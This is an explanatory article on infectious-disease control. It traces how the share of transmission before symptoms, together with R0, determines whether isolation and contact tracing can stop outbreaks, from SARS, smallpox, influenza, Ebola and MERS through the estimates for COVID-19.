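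Contact tracing depends on effective isolation because it starts from isolated patients. If health workers miss a quarter of the people who fall ill, they also can't ask those people whom they met. Delays between isolating a patient and reaching the contacts also weaken tracing, and long enough delays make it no better than isolation alone. But tracing can make up for slow isolation, because contacts who are already in quarantine when their symptoms begin are isolated without further delay. Tracing can therefore be useful even when θ is low enough for isolation to work in theory.

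### The simulation used to check the equations

To keep the tracing equations manageable, Fraser and colleagues treated isolating a patient and tracing that patient's contacts as independent events. In practice, isolating a patient leads to tracing their contacts. The equations therefore overstate how well tracing works, because they include traced contacts of patients who were never isolated.

To see how much this mattered, the team built a simulation that tracks each person in short time steps. At every step, anyone not in isolation infects a random number of new people, with an average set by β(τ). Each new case has an incubation period drawn at random from S(τ). When that period ends, the simulation isolates the person with probability εI and, if it does, quarantines each person they have infected with probability εT. Quarantined people do not name their own contacts until they develop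 symptoms. The team shortened the time step until the results stopped changing.

Without tracing, the simulation's average results matched the equations exactly. They also matched with tracing if isolation was perfect. When isolation was imperfect, the equations overstated the benefit of tracing, sometimes by a lot. The team then gave each simulated person two unrelated incubation periods, one for the timing of isolation and one for the start of tracing. The mismatch disappeared, which showed that it arose because the equations left out the link between the two events.

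Fraser and colleagues used the simulation for every published threshold that involves tracing. For each combination of R0 and θ, they ran it 100 times and looked for the point where infections neither grew nor declined on average. They covered isolation at 100%, 90% and 75% efficacy, with and without tracing, and always assumed that tracing was perfect. The thresholds for isolation alone come straight from the formula and do not depend on the exact shape of the two curves. Scarabel and colleagues later dealt with the gap in the equations using a model that keeps the link between diagnosing a patient and tracing the contacts, although it assumes that tracers reach contacts, and the contacts of infected contacts, instantly.

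### SARS, smallpox, influenza and HIV compared

Fraser and colleagues then placed four viral infections on the same scale, using estimates from published studies.

| Disease | R0 | θ | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 (Hong Kong); just over 1 to 7 (from growth rates) | Under 11% | Hong Kong patient records and viral loads | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | An outbreak in Nigeria in 1967 | Isolation with tracing is enough |
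| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30 to 50% | A boarding-school outbreak (R0); experimental infections (θ) | Very difficult, even with both measures at 90% |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Over 80% | Spread in sub-Saharan Africa (R0); time from infection to AIDS (θ) | Both measures would do little |

The SARS figure is a deliberate overestimate. The incubation period averaged 4.25 days, and the amount of virus peaked 5 to 10 days after symptoms began. The team used the earliest peak, which puts maximum infectiousness 9.25 days after infection. About one person in ten would still have had no symptoms by then, because incubation periods varied so much, and this accounts for most of the 11%. The method also assumes that infectiousness depends only on time since infection, so it counts someone with an unusually long incubation period as highly infectious on day nine, even if they still feel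 well. In the SARS patients doctors studied, however, the virus built up during the illness. The team gave no lower limit because nobody had confirmed a case of transmission before symptoms.

With θ at 11%, perfect isolation would keep R below 1 even at an R0 of 7. At an R0 of 4, isolation would have to be about 84% effective. Both results assume that patients are isolated as soon as they fall ill, but in Hong Kong delays of two days or more persisted throughout the epidemic. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* (Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek, 2006) used an average delay of 3.67 days, taken from the SARS records. Adding that delay to the 2004 calculation raises θ for SARS to roughly 30%. Perfect isolation would then bring an R0 of 3 down to about 0.9, which leaves almost no room for error. This θ is again an overestimate, but the result suggests that isolating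 patients after several days of illness was not a reliable way to end the epidemic by itself. Hong Kong also needed the drop in contacts and the better infection control in hospitals, to which the 2003 analysis had given most of the credit.

Smallpox has a low θ, but it is still difficult to control because its R0 is so high that isolation has to be nearly perfect. The estimates come from 32 cases in the Nigerian town of Abakaliki, 30 of them among members of a church that refused vaccination. *Modelling and Bayesian analysis of the Abakaliki smallpox data* (Stockdale, Kypraios and O'Neill, 2016) reports the original estimates alongside a new analysis of the same outbreak. The original study, by Martin Eichner and Klaus Dietz, put R0 at 6.87 and estimated that a patient infected an average of 0.16 people during the fever before the rash. The new analysis gives 7.96 and 0.53.

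The number of people each patient infects before the rash is R0θ, which must be below 1 for isolation to work. Both estimates are below 1, but their uncertainty ranges extend to 1.31 and 1.36, so even perfect isolation at the rash might still fail to stop a smallpox outbreak. On the central estimates, isolation would have to be about 88% effective with the original figures and 94% with the newer ones. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that 90% effective isolation does not guarantee control. They predicted that adding effective contact tracing would readily control smallpox even at an R0 of 10. They thought other models from the same period had produced less hopeful results largely because those models assumed far too much transmission before the rash.

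The conclusion about influenza rests on weaker evidence. The upper limit for R0 comes from one outbreak in a boys' boarding school in 1978, where the virus could spread much more easily than in a town, and nobody could set a lower limit for a strain that did not yet exist. The range for θ, 30% to 50%, combines an unpublished experiment from a Soviet laboratory with measurements of how much virus people shed. Perfect isolation can work only if R0 is below 3.3 when θ is 30%, or below 2 when θ is 50%. In theory, a new strain with an R0 of 1.5 and a θ of 40% could be controlled if isolation were only 56% effective. The stronger objection is practical, because influenza's incubation period is about two days and tracers would have to find contacts within hours, which Fraser and colleagues thought would probably be unfeasible.

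For HIV the relevant symptoms are those of AIDS, which usually appear years after infection. θ is at least 80% if people transmit the virus evenly over that time, and close to 100% if they transmit it mostly in the first weeks. Even at 80%, acting only after patients developed AIDS would stop an epidemic only if R0 were below 1.25. "Isolation" here means giving up the behaviour that spreads the virus. The model leaves out backward tracing, which might find infected people long before they became ill, and it does not include testing. According to Thompson and colleagues, the course of the HIV pandemic later changed partly because of programmes that test widely and treat people as soon as they test positive, which makes them less likely to infect others. These programmes need not wait for symptoms, so a θ defined by the onset of AIDS no longer limits them.

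### What the model leaves out

The model assumes uniform mixing, in which every susceptible person is equally likely to catch the infection. In the Nigerian outbreak, however, most transmission took place inside a few housing compounds. Models that treat the 120 church members as one evenly mixing group typically give an R0 only slightly above 1, while models that include the compounds give 7 or 8. With an R0 of 1.1, isolation could in principle work with θ as high as 90%, but with an R0 of 8 the limit is 12.5%. Stockdale and colleagues point out that their R0 is hard to interpret, because an infected person in a small compound soon runs out of people to infect. They concluded that control measures were only part of the reason the outbreak ended.

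The model also leaves out superspreading, although Fraser and colleagues acknowledged that isolating the SARS superspreaders early would have had a dramatic effect. It does not include any link between how infectious people are and how soon they develop symptoms. If the most infectious people develop symptoms early, isolation will work better than the rule predicts.

The main version also leaves out speed. It assumes no delays, so the generation time drops out of the threshold, which is the same whether cases double every two days or every two years. In a real outbreak, a fast disease leaves less time to find contacts and can soon produce more cases than the tracers can interview, so isolation and tracing may stop working even though R0 and θ have not changed. Thompson and colleagues add that people may not comply, and that a country with few laboratories or hospital beds may be unable to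 contain a disease that a richer one could. They still regard R0 and θ together as a useful rule of thumb, which seems fair. A θ well above 1/R0 is good reason to doubt that isolation alone will work, but even when θ is below the limit, success depends on how quickly and thoroughly people carry out the measures.

### Measuring θ during an outbreak

Fraser and colleagues considered it a major advantage that health workers can estimate θ from the first few hundred cases. Contact tracers already record who infected whom and when each person fell ill, so they need only count the infections in which the infector had no symptoms at the time. Once laboratories have identified the virus, they can estimate θ separately by tracking patients' symptoms and viral loads over time.

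As in the Guangdong outbreak, though, quick isolation skews the recorded infections towards early ones, and Thompson and colleagues warn that this raises the measured θ. For the disease with an R0 of 3 and θ at 10%, an average case infects 0.3 people before symptoms and 2.7 after if there are no control measures. If isolation prevents 74% of the later infections, 0.7 remain, and the total falls to 1.0. Tracers would then find that 30% of infections come from people without symptoms, although the disease has not changed. Anyone who put that 30% into the rule with an R0 of 3 would conclude that isolation had to be about 95% effective, when 74% was just enough to stop the growth.

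Estimates of θ from different outbreaks are therefore comparable only if researchers account for how quickly sick people were isolated. Tracing records can also err in the other direction and give too low a count. Tracers usually start with someone who is ill, so they are more likely to miss infections from people who never developed symptoms.

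## 2005 to 2019: Testing the rule on other diseases

SARS could not be an independent test of the 2004 rule, because Fraser and colleagues had devised the rule to explain SARS. Over the next 15 years, researchers studied delays, incomplete tracing and superspreading, which the original model had simplified or left out. Outbreaks of influenza, Ebola and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) during this period can also be compared with the rule's predictions.

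### How quickly tracers have to work

The 2004 results assumed that tracers reached every contact. Klinkenberg and colleagues asked what fraction of contacts tracers need to reach, and how soon. They counted only the infections a person causes before being detected. To compare diseases, they set that number at 1.5 per case without tracing.

If tracers always reach contacts before they become infectious, tracing a third of them prevents a third of infections, which lowers a reproduction number of 1.5 to 1. How close tracing comes to this for a given disease depends on how long people take to become infectious.

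| Disease | Infection to detection | Infection to becoming infectious | Contacts to trace | Delay at which this is no longer enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 19 days | 15 days | One-third | About 9 days |
| SARS | 7.5 days | 5 days | Under one-third | About 3 days |
| Influenza | 5 days | Half a day | Almost all | Half a day or less |

Controlling SARS takes less contact tracing than the simple calculation suggests because the time to detection varies so much between patients. The few patients who go undetected for a long time cause many of the infections. Some of the people they infect fall ill quickly, and tracers can work backwards from them to find the undetected patient.

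The influenza result is partly due to Klinkenberg and colleagues' use of the SARS delay between symptoms and detection, 3.67 days, for all three diseases. By then, most influenza patients are no longer infectious. Isolation would work better than the model predicts if people stayed at home on the first day of a fever. A rapid test would let tracers look for an infected person's contacts without waiting for that person to develop symptoms. In the model, this helped most with influenza, though probably not enough to control it.

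### When quarantine is worth the cost

In 2006 Day, Park and colleagues, in *When Is Quarantine a Useful Control Strategy for Emerging Infectious Diseases?*, calculated how many infections quarantine prevents when isolation alone already keeps R below 1. Such an outbreak ends by itself after an average of I₀/(1 − R) cases, where I₀ is the number of cases at the start. Quarantine lowers R by some fraction e, so the benefit is the difference between two totals:

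infections averted = I₀/(1 − R) − I₀/(1 − (1 − e)R)

The fraction e is the probability that an infected person enters quarantine before falling ill, multiplied by the share of that person's onward infections that quarantine prevents. If quarantine does not also speed up isolation, that share is at most θ.

If one case arrives and R is 0.5 under isolation, the outbreak will average two cases in total. Perfect quarantine would leave only the first, averting one infection on average. The benefit of quarantine grows quickly as R approaches 1.

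| R with isolation alone | Average total cases per initial case | Averted if e = 1 | Averted if e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 16.5 |

For SARS, Day and colleagues estimated that R under isolation alone was between 0.28 and 0.46. They concluded that health authorities would gain more from faster and more secure isolation than from mass quarantine. They derived the estimate indirectly, from the parameters of an earlier SARS model. If patients typically spent several days at home before isolation, R may have been closer to 0.9. At that level, even a quarantine that prevents only a tenth of transmission averts nearly five infections for each initial case. Whether quarantine was worthwhile against SARS therefore depends on how well each city isolated its patients, which is the hardest thing to reconstruct afterwards.

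Day and colleagues also suggested a cheaper alternative to quarantine, in which health workers tell exposed people to go to hospital at the first sign of illness and otherwise leave them free. This gives nearly the same benefit if quarantine works mainly by speeding up isolation.

### Quarantine compared with symptom monitoring

Officials faced that choice during the West African Ebola epidemic. In an interview with the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2017), the epidemiologist Corey Peak recalled that officials in New Jersey put a nurse returning from West Africa in a quarantine tent, then released her to have her symptoms monitored at home.

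In *Comparing nonpharmaceutical interventions for containing emerging epidemics* (2017), Peak, Childs and colleagues simulated quarantine and symptom monitoring for seven diseases: Ebola, hepatitis A, influenza A, MERS, pertussis (whooping cough), SARS and smallpox. Under symptom monitoring, health workers check on contacts once or twice a day and isolate anyone who falls ill. Each simulated patient has an incubation period and infectiousness that rises to a peak and then falls. Because the start of infectiousness is hard to observe, the team estimated it by searching for values that reproduced the published intervals between the onset of one patient's symptoms and the next patient's.

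They then assumed a good but imperfect health system, in which tracers found 90% of contacts with a delay of about half a day and isolation prevented 90% of transmission. Under those conditions, either policy controlled Ebola and MERS, only quarantine controlled hepatitis A, and neither controlled pertussis. The MERS result means little because they used an R0 of 0.95, at which the disease would usually die out without any measures.

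When Peak and colleagues gave all seven diseases an R0 of about 2.75, the results still differed widely. How much quarantine added to monitoring depended especially on how long people are infectious and whether they become infectious before or after their symptoms begin. Quarantine had the largest advantage for diseases with a short infectious period that starts early. It cut R by more than 65% compared with monitoring for influenza A and hepatitis A, but added little for SARS or Ebola.

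Thorough, fast tracing improved quarantine more than it improved monitoring, but monitoring was nearly as effective as quarantine if health workers isolated people promptly once they fell ill. With near-perfect tracing and isolation, an Ebola-like disease with an R0 below about 2.5 could be controlled even if people became infectious several days before they had symptoms.

These results support Fraser and colleagues' emphasis on R0 and θ, but they are not an independent test of it, because Peak and colleagues restricted their search to values found in earlier studies. For SARS and Ebola, those limits ruled out any infectiousness before symptoms.

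### How superspreading changes the odds

In these simulations, superspreading had almost no effect on how much either policy reduced R, but it shortened chains of transmission. With R at 0.75, a chain started by one case ended after an average of 1.4 generations when superspreading was moderate and 0.26 when it was strong.

In 2005, epidemiologists described this effect mathematically, using contact-tracing records from eight diseases. They described the number of people each case infects by its average, R, and a second number, k, which is smaller when transmission is more uneven. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* cites k values of 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS. When k is small, it is roughly the fraction of cases responsible for 80% of infections, so about 16% of SARS patients caused 80% of the spread.

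A chain dies out if every person infected by the first case starts a chain that dies out. If z is the probability that this happens, the standard model gives:

z = (1 + R(1 − z)/k)^(−k)

With R at 3 and k at 0.16, the probability z that an outbreak from one imported case dies out without intervention is 0.76. If all cases were equally infectious, z would be 0.06. When infectiousness varies this much, the outbreaks that survive grow explosively because they usually include a superspreader.

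The same reasoning favours measures that stop some cases completely over measures that make everyone somewhat less infectious. Suppose R is 3. Halving every person's infectiousness would reduce it to 1.5, and so would perfectly isolating a random half of cases. With k at 0.16, a single imported case would then have a 10% chance of starting a lasting outbreak under the first policy but 5% under the second, because half of all first cases would be isolated and infect nobody. If health workers could identify and isolate the most infectious 16% of patients in advance, R would fall from 3 to 0.6, compared with about 2.5 if they isolated a random 16%.

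Nobody can usually identify superspreaders in advance. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* notes that researchers still do not fully understand why some respiratory infections spread this way. Some superspreaders meet many people, so they also tend to catch the infection early and then become immune. Others are biologically more infectious and may keep appearing throughout an outbreak. Health workers can target the places where superspreading happens, such as crowded hospital wards, more easily than they can target superspreaders.

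### Influenza: the plan to stop a pandemic at its source

Isolation and tracing looked unpromising against influenza, but governments were worried about H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Researchers therefore studied giving antiviral drugs to everyone near the first cases, whether or not they felt ill, so that health workers would not need to find out which contacts were infected.

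In *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia* (2005), Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues simulated this plan for 85 million people in and around Thailand. They assumed that half of infections were too mild for a doctor to recognise, that health workers detected 90% of the rest, and that drugs reached people two days after each detection. The response began after 20 detected cases.

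Treating only the patient's household, school and workplace reliably stopped the virus if R0 was 1.25 or less. Treating everyone within five kilometres raised that limit to 1.5 but used about two million courses of drugs. If the authorities also restricted travel in and out of the area, and capped the number of people treated around each case in cities, the limit was 1.8. Closing schools and workplaces as well raised it to 1.9. A stockpile of three million courses was enough for the versions that used fewer drugs.

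Timing was crucial because, with R0 at 1.5 and no response, infections mostly stayed near the first case for 30 days but spread across the country between days 60 and 90. CIDRAP's *Two studies model containment strategies for pandemic flu* also reported on a second model, released at about the same time, of 500,000 people in rural Southeast Asia. In that model, antiviral drugs alone worked up to an R0 of about 1.6.

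The next pandemic began in North America with an H1N1 strain from pigs. *Early Outbreak of 2009 Influenza A (H1N1) in Mexico* uses routine surveillance data to show that an epidemic was probably under way in Mexico in February and March 2009, before anyone had identified the virus. It estimates R0 at 1.25 for the whole country and 1.59 for Mexico City, with wide margins of error. Both values fall within the range that Ferguson and colleagues had considered containable.

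The plan required action after about 20 detected cases, but by late April the virus had infected an estimated 23,000 people in Mexico (range 6,000 to 32,000). It had passed through 14 to 73 generations of human transmission, according to *Pandemic potential of a strain of influenza A (H1N1)* (Fraser, 2009). At the 2.6 days per generation that Ferguson and colleagues used, that is between five weeks and six months of spread.

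On 27 April WHO raised its pandemic alert to phase 4, a stage when its guidance still allowed for containment. But Keiji Fukuda of WHO said the virus was already "too widespread to make containment a feasible consideration" (CIDRAP, *WHO raises pandemic alert to phase 4*, 2009). More than 50 countries had confirmed cases by the end of May (*Why Was the 2009 Influenza Pandemic in England So Small?*), and WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June.

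The 2004 analysis predicted that influenza would be very difficult to control, and the outcome was consistent with that. The outcome is weak evidence for the rule, though, because nobody tried the containment plan at the source. The plan had already failed at detection, because doctors had to notice a new virus among patients who mostly seemed to have ordinary flu. A human outbreak of H5N1 as deadly as the known cases would have been much easier to notice.

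### Ebola: easy to control in theory

Ebola, by contrast, spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died, and patients become more infectious as they get sicker. Peak and colleagues used an R0 of 1.83 and assumed that infectiousness begins about eight hours after the first symptoms. With θ at or near zero, the 2004 rule requires isolation to prevent only about 45% of transmission. Even so, the 2014 to 2016 epidemic caused more than 28,000 reported cases and 11,000 deaths, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

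The first known patient fell ill in a Guinean village in December 2013, but laboratories did not identify Ebola until March 2014. The region had no experience of Ebola outbreaks, and early symptoms such as fever, vomiting and diarrhoea are easy to mistake for malaria or cholera. After Ebola was identified, patients still typically reached hospital about five days after falling ill. Many never went, and their relatives caught the virus while nursing them or washing their bodies for burial. In the Liberian capital, Monrovia, treatment centres ran out of beds in late summer 2014 and turned patients away.

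For an R0 of 1.83, isolation can contain an epidemic only if less than 55% of transmission happens before patients are isolated. A patient who dies at home and has a traditional funeral is never isolated, so all the infections they cause count toward that share. An epidemic can therefore grow even though the virus hardly spreads before symptoms.

Nigeria recognised Ebola faster. In July 2014 an infected traveller collapsed at the airport in Lagos, a city of well over ten million people. Doctors soon suspected Ebola and kept him in hospital. Tracers followed almost 900 contacts, and the outbreak ended with 20 cases. The epidemic also declined in the three worst-affected countries as new treatment centres opened, burial teams took over funerals and tracing improved. Most of that decline came before an effective vaccine was available, so the basic measures could work against Ebola even after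 a very late start.

Slow recognition of outbreaks was an old problem. WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* describes an outbreak of nearly 300 cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1995. The virus had been passing between people for weeks before the outbreak was recognized, and hospitals had helped to spread it.

### MERS in South Korea

MERS is caused by a coronavirus that people catch mainly from camels. It had rarely spread far between people before May 2015, when a man who had returned from the Middle East started an outbreak in South Korea that infected 186 people and killed 38. He fell ill on 11 May and visited several clinics and hospitals before doctors diagnosed him on 20 May. One of the patients he infected then spent about two days in a crowded emergency department in Seoul and infected around 80 people.

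The R0 of MERS is just below 1 on average across many places, but that average was a poor guide to how the virus would spread in a busy ward where nobody suspected it. Once the authorities knew which hospitals were affected, they isolated patients and quarantined nearly 17,000 people, and new cases stopped in early July. As in Toronto in 2003, the virus spread widely until doctors recognised it, and the usual measures then ended the outbreak.

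### What planners expected by 2019

According to WHO's review of the response to the 2009 pandemic, health authorities had learned from SARS that they needed to detect unusual outbreaks early and report them openly. They had also come to appreciate more fully what isolation and quarantine can achieve.

Planners did not expect the same measures to work against influenza. In October 2019 WHO advised countries against general use of contact tracing and quarantine of exposed people in an influenza pandemic. The National Academies' *Evidence-Based Practice for Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2020) recommended quarantine only after officials had considered the disease's characteristics, the likely harms and the feasibility of quarantine. It found strong evidence that quarantine can reduce transmission in some circumstances, but also that housing exposed people together can spread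 infections like influenza among them.

Planners thus had two main models for respiratory epidemics. Countries would try to slow pandemic influenza and reduce its harm, but they could hope to stop a coronavirus, as they had stopped SARS and the Korean outbreak of MERS. They could reasonably expect that a new coronavirus would also spread mostly from visibly ill people, often in hospitals.

The evidence for that expectation was thin because it came from only two viruses. Four other human coronaviruses, which usually cause only colds, were already circulating worldwide. Even for MERS, Peak and colleagues' best-fitting estimate was that people became infectious about a day and a half before their symptoms, although the uncertainty range included no gap. A virus's family does not determine θ, so researchers have to estimate it for each new disease.

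## 2020 and 2021: How presymptomatic spread of COVID-19 was discovered and measured

On 14 January 2020, WHO announced that there was no clear evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Six days later it reported such evidence, and countries hurried to find and isolate the sick, as Savvides and Siegel (2020) recount in *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*. That response suited a virus like the one that caused SARS. But before the end of the month, China's health minister warned that people might pass on the new virus during the incubation period, according to Science Chronicle's *NEJM study claiming novel coronavirus can be transmitted during incubation period flawed* (2020).

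Interviews with early patients in Wuhan also suggested that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. After the city closed its Huanan seafood market on 1 January, 240 patients told investigators that they had not been to any such market. Of these, 200 (83%) did not recall meeting anyone with respiratory symptoms. Some had probably failed to notice a cough, since few people knew about the disease then. But Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, doubted that poor memory explained so many of the answers. Their team included Christophe Fraser, the first author of the 2004 paper.

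### The Munich cluster

On 30 January 2020, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a letter by Rothe and colleagues that seemed to settle whether people could spread COVID-19 before they had symptoms. A woman from Shanghai had visited a company near Munich between 19 and 22 January. A German colleague who met her on the 20th and 21st later developed a cough and a fever of 39.1°C, felt better and returned to work on 27 January. That day, the woman told the company that she had tested positive. According to the letter, she had been well throughout her stay and had fallen ill only on the flight home.

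Rothe and colleagues had not spoken to her. Other patients had told them she seemed well, as Chen reported in *German study on coronavirus carrier with 'no symptoms' was flawed*. A supplement to the letter later gave her own account, from an interview on 5 February (summarised in Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, *Transmission of 2019-nCoV infection from an asymptomatic contact in Germany*, 2020). After the first day of meetings she had felt a bit warm and taken a pill that she said contained acetaminophen (paracetamol). The next day she had minor aches and felt tired, which she put down to jet lag, and on her last day she felt somewhat cold, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

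Her account meant that the letter no longer proved transmission by someone without symptoms. Scientific American's *Study Reports First Case of Coronavirus Spread by Asymptomatic Person* (2020) now carries an editor's note about the faulty information. The correction changed much less for outbreak control, because few people would isolate themselves over tiredness after a long flight, and her colleagues had noticed nothing wrong. If θ is the share of transmission that happens before anyone can recognise a case, the infections she caused count towards it whether or not she had symptoms. Her German colleague may also have caught the virus at the first day's meetings, before she felt warm.

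A later investigation traced the cluster through four generations of infection. It found that some patients had caught the virus before or just as their infector's symptoms began, according to DW's *Coronavirus study recalls Germany's 'Patient Zero'* (2020). By then health workers elsewhere had found many similar cases.

### Contact tracing and viral loads

Investigators in Singapore described seven clusters in which presymptomatic transmission was the most likely explanation. Ten people appeared to have caught the virus one to three days before their infector fell ill. Chinese contact-tracing reports gave larger numbers. In *Serial Interval and Generation Interval for Imported and Local Infectors*, 135 of 509 infected contacts (26.5%) had first been exposed before their infector's symptoms began. The date of first exposure is only a rough guide to when they caught the virus, because many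 contacts met their infector more than once.

The Munich dispute had shown that investigators could rarely rule out mild symptoms that a patient had overlooked or forgotten. The list of recognised symptoms was also growing. Researchers first reported loss of smell in late February, and WHO added it to its list on 17 April. Before then, investigators could easily have counted a patient whose only symptom was loss of smell as symptom-free.

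Measurements of the virus itself did not depend on memory. Savvides and Siegel reviewed eight studies that repeatedly swabbed hospital patients. All eight found the most virus around the time swabbing began, whereas in SARS the amount had peaked in the second week of illness. This suggested a peak close to the onset of symptoms, but its exact timing was unclear because none of the patients had been swabbed before they fell ill. In China, people waited an average of 2.5 days after their first symptoms before seeing a doctor, so the peak could have come before or after symptoms began.

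Some teams also tried to grow live virus from their swabs. One succeeded only with samples containing more than a million copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre, and with none taken after the eighth day. Another grew virus from residents of a nursing home in Washington State who had no symptoms at the time, although early symptoms are hard to recognise in elderly people. Hakki and colleagues later found that people shed live virus for a median of five days, mostly after symptoms began.

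By mid-2020 there was little doubt that presymptomatic transmission happened. The harder task was to estimate how much of the spread it caused.

### Estimating when transmission happened

Contact tracers can usually record when two people fell ill, but rarely the moment when one infected the other. Researchers can estimate that moment because the time between the two people's first symptoms, the serial interval, has two parts:

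serial interval = time from the infector's first symptoms to transmission + the infected person's incubation period

The time from the infector's first symptoms to transmission is negative if transmission happened first. Suppose Clara falls ill on 10 March and Dan, whom she infected, falls ill on 14 March. The serial interval is four days. If Dan's incubation period was five days, he caught the virus on 9 March, the day before Clara's symptoms began. If it was three days, he caught it on 11 March. Nobody knows Dan's incubation period, but with enough pairs, researchers can estimate when transmission tends to happen from how incubation periods vary in general.

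In a hypothetical disease, half of all incubation periods last four days and half last six. An infected person can transmit it one day before their symptoms start, one day after or three days after. The second column shows the serial intervals that contact tracers record for 100 pairs.

| Serial interval | Pairs recorded | Infected 1 day before symptoms | Infected 1 day after | Infected 3 days after |
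|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 7 days | 25 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| 9 days | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The other columns can be worked out by starting with the shortest interval. An interval of three days is possible only if transmission happened the day before the infector's symptoms began and the incubation period was four days. Another 25 people in the five-day row must have caught the virus at the same stage but had incubation periods of six days. The remaining 15 people in that row were therefore infected one day after the infector's symptoms began, and the rest of the table can be filled in the same way. Half of the transmission was presymptomatic, even though every infector fell ill before the person they infected.

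Real incubation periods vary continuously, so researchers do this with a computer. They assume a general shape for the infectiousness curve, calculate the serial intervals it would produce, and adjust the curve until the calculated intervals match the recorded ones. The presymptomatic share is then the area under the curve before symptoms begin, divided by the total area under it. This share equals θ only if everyone who catches the virus eventually falls ill.

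*Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset* compiled 873 infector-infectee pairs from China in January and February 2020, with an average serial interval of 4.64 days. Subtracting 5.5 days, the average incubation period several teams used, puts transmission, on average, almost a day before the infector's symptoms began.

### The main estimates

*Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* by He and colleagues (2020) gave one of the most influential early estimates of presymptomatic spread. They measured viral loads in 94 patients and analysed the symptom dates of 77 transmission pairs. They estimated that 44% of transmission was presymptomatic, as *Persistent Detection and Infectious Potential of SARS-CoV-2 Virus in Clinical Specimens* reports. By their estimate, infectiousness began 2.3 days before symptoms (95% interval 0.8 to 3.0) and peaked 0.7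 days before them.

Ashcroft, Huisman and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 infectivity profile correction*, then found a mistake in the computer code. The program started with a curve on which infectiousness began 2.5 days before symptoms. Under that curve, an infected person could not fall ill more than 2.5 days before their infector. When the data included such a pair, the program dropped it without warning instead of moving the start of the curve earlier. It dropped only two of the 77 pairs, but those two had the most information about early transmission.

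Restoring both pairs barely changed the presymptomatic share, which was 43.7% (26.4% to 64.5%). However, the proportion of presymptomatic transmission that fell within two days of the first symptoms dropped from 98% on the published curve to 61% on the corrected one. Tracers who asked patients only about the two days before symptoms would therefore miss many more infected contacts than the original paper suggested. *Pathogenesis, Symptomatology, and Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* cites the corrected figures from He and colleagues, which put the presymptomatic share at 44% (30% to 57%) and the peak of infectiousness at symptom onset. Infectiousness could begin as early as 12.3 days before symptoms, but less than 0.1% of transmission happened seven or more days before them.

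For each of 40 pairs, Ferretti and colleagues calculated the probability that transmission came before symptoms, and the average was 37% (27.5% to 45%). They also built a model with four routes of transmission, in which an average case infected 0.9 people before symptoms, 0.8 after, 0.2 through contaminated surroundings and 0.1 by people who never developed symptoms. Direct transmission from people with symptoms made up 38% of the total, so θ, the remaining share, was 0.62 (0.50 to 0.92). This θ is broader than the one in the 2004 paper because it includes transmission through contaminated surroundings, whose 10% share was an assumption.

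In *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021) calculated θ under a range of plausible assumptions. Their central scenario assumes that infectiousness peaks on day 5, the median incubation period, and that 30% of infected people never develop symptoms and are 75% as infectious as those who do. In this scenario, people without symptoms cause 59% of transmission: 35% comes from people who are presymptomatic and 24% from people who never develop symptoms. Moving the peak a day earlier raises the total to 67%, and moving it a day later lowers it to 51%. The 59% has no confidence interval because Johansson and colleagues did not fit the model to transmission data.

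The largest set of pairs was in *High infectiousness immediately before COVID-19 symptom onset* by Hart, Maini and Thompson (2021), who combined 191 pairs from five studies. Their best-fitting model gave a presymptomatic share of 65% (53% to 77%), and their three other models gave 49% to 56%. These percentages leave out people who never develop symptoms. Hart and colleagues added them with this formula:

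θ = (a × x + (1 − a) × q) / (a × x + (1 − a))

Here q is the presymptomatic share, a is the proportion of infected people who never develop symptoms, and x is the number of people each of them infects relative to other cases. Hart and colleagues assumed average values of 31% for a and 0.44 for x. With those values, θ is about 71% if the presymptomatic share is 65%, and about 57% if it is 49%.

The percentages that these teams reported are easier to compare in separate columns.

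| Estimate | Based on | Presymptomatic share among people who develop symptoms | θ, including people who never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, corrected | 77 pairs | 44% (30–57%) | Not included |
| Ferretti and colleagues, pairs | 40 pairs | 37% (28–45%) | Not included |
| Ferretti and colleagues, model | Early growth in China, 40 pairs and assumptions | 55% (37–72%) | 62% (50–92%), with contaminated surroundings |
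| Johansson and colleagues | Scenarios | About 46% | 59%, no interval |
| Hart and colleagues, best fit | 191 pairs | 65% (53–77%) | About 71% |
| Hart and colleagues, other models | The same 191 pairs | 49–56% | About 57–63% |

Counting only transmission from people who develop symptoms, the 59% from Johansson and colleagues becomes a presymptomatic share of 35 out of 76, or about 46%, compared with 65% from Hart and colleagues. The estimates also share data, since the 191 pairs include data from both He and colleagues and Ferretti and colleagues. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker confirmation than if each team had collected its own pairs.

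### Why the estimates differ

Hart and colleagues compared models using the same data, so the differences between the models come from their assumptions. They scored each model on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. A lower score is better, and a gap of less than about two is usually too small to favour one model over another.

| Assumption about infectiousness | Presymptomatic share | Score relative to the best model |
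|---|---|---|
| Changes when symptoms begin | 65% (53–77%) | 0 |
| Stays the same when symptoms begin | 56% (50–62%) | 1.3 |
| Presymptomatic part of the curve stretches with the incubation period | 55% (48–62%) | 5.1 |
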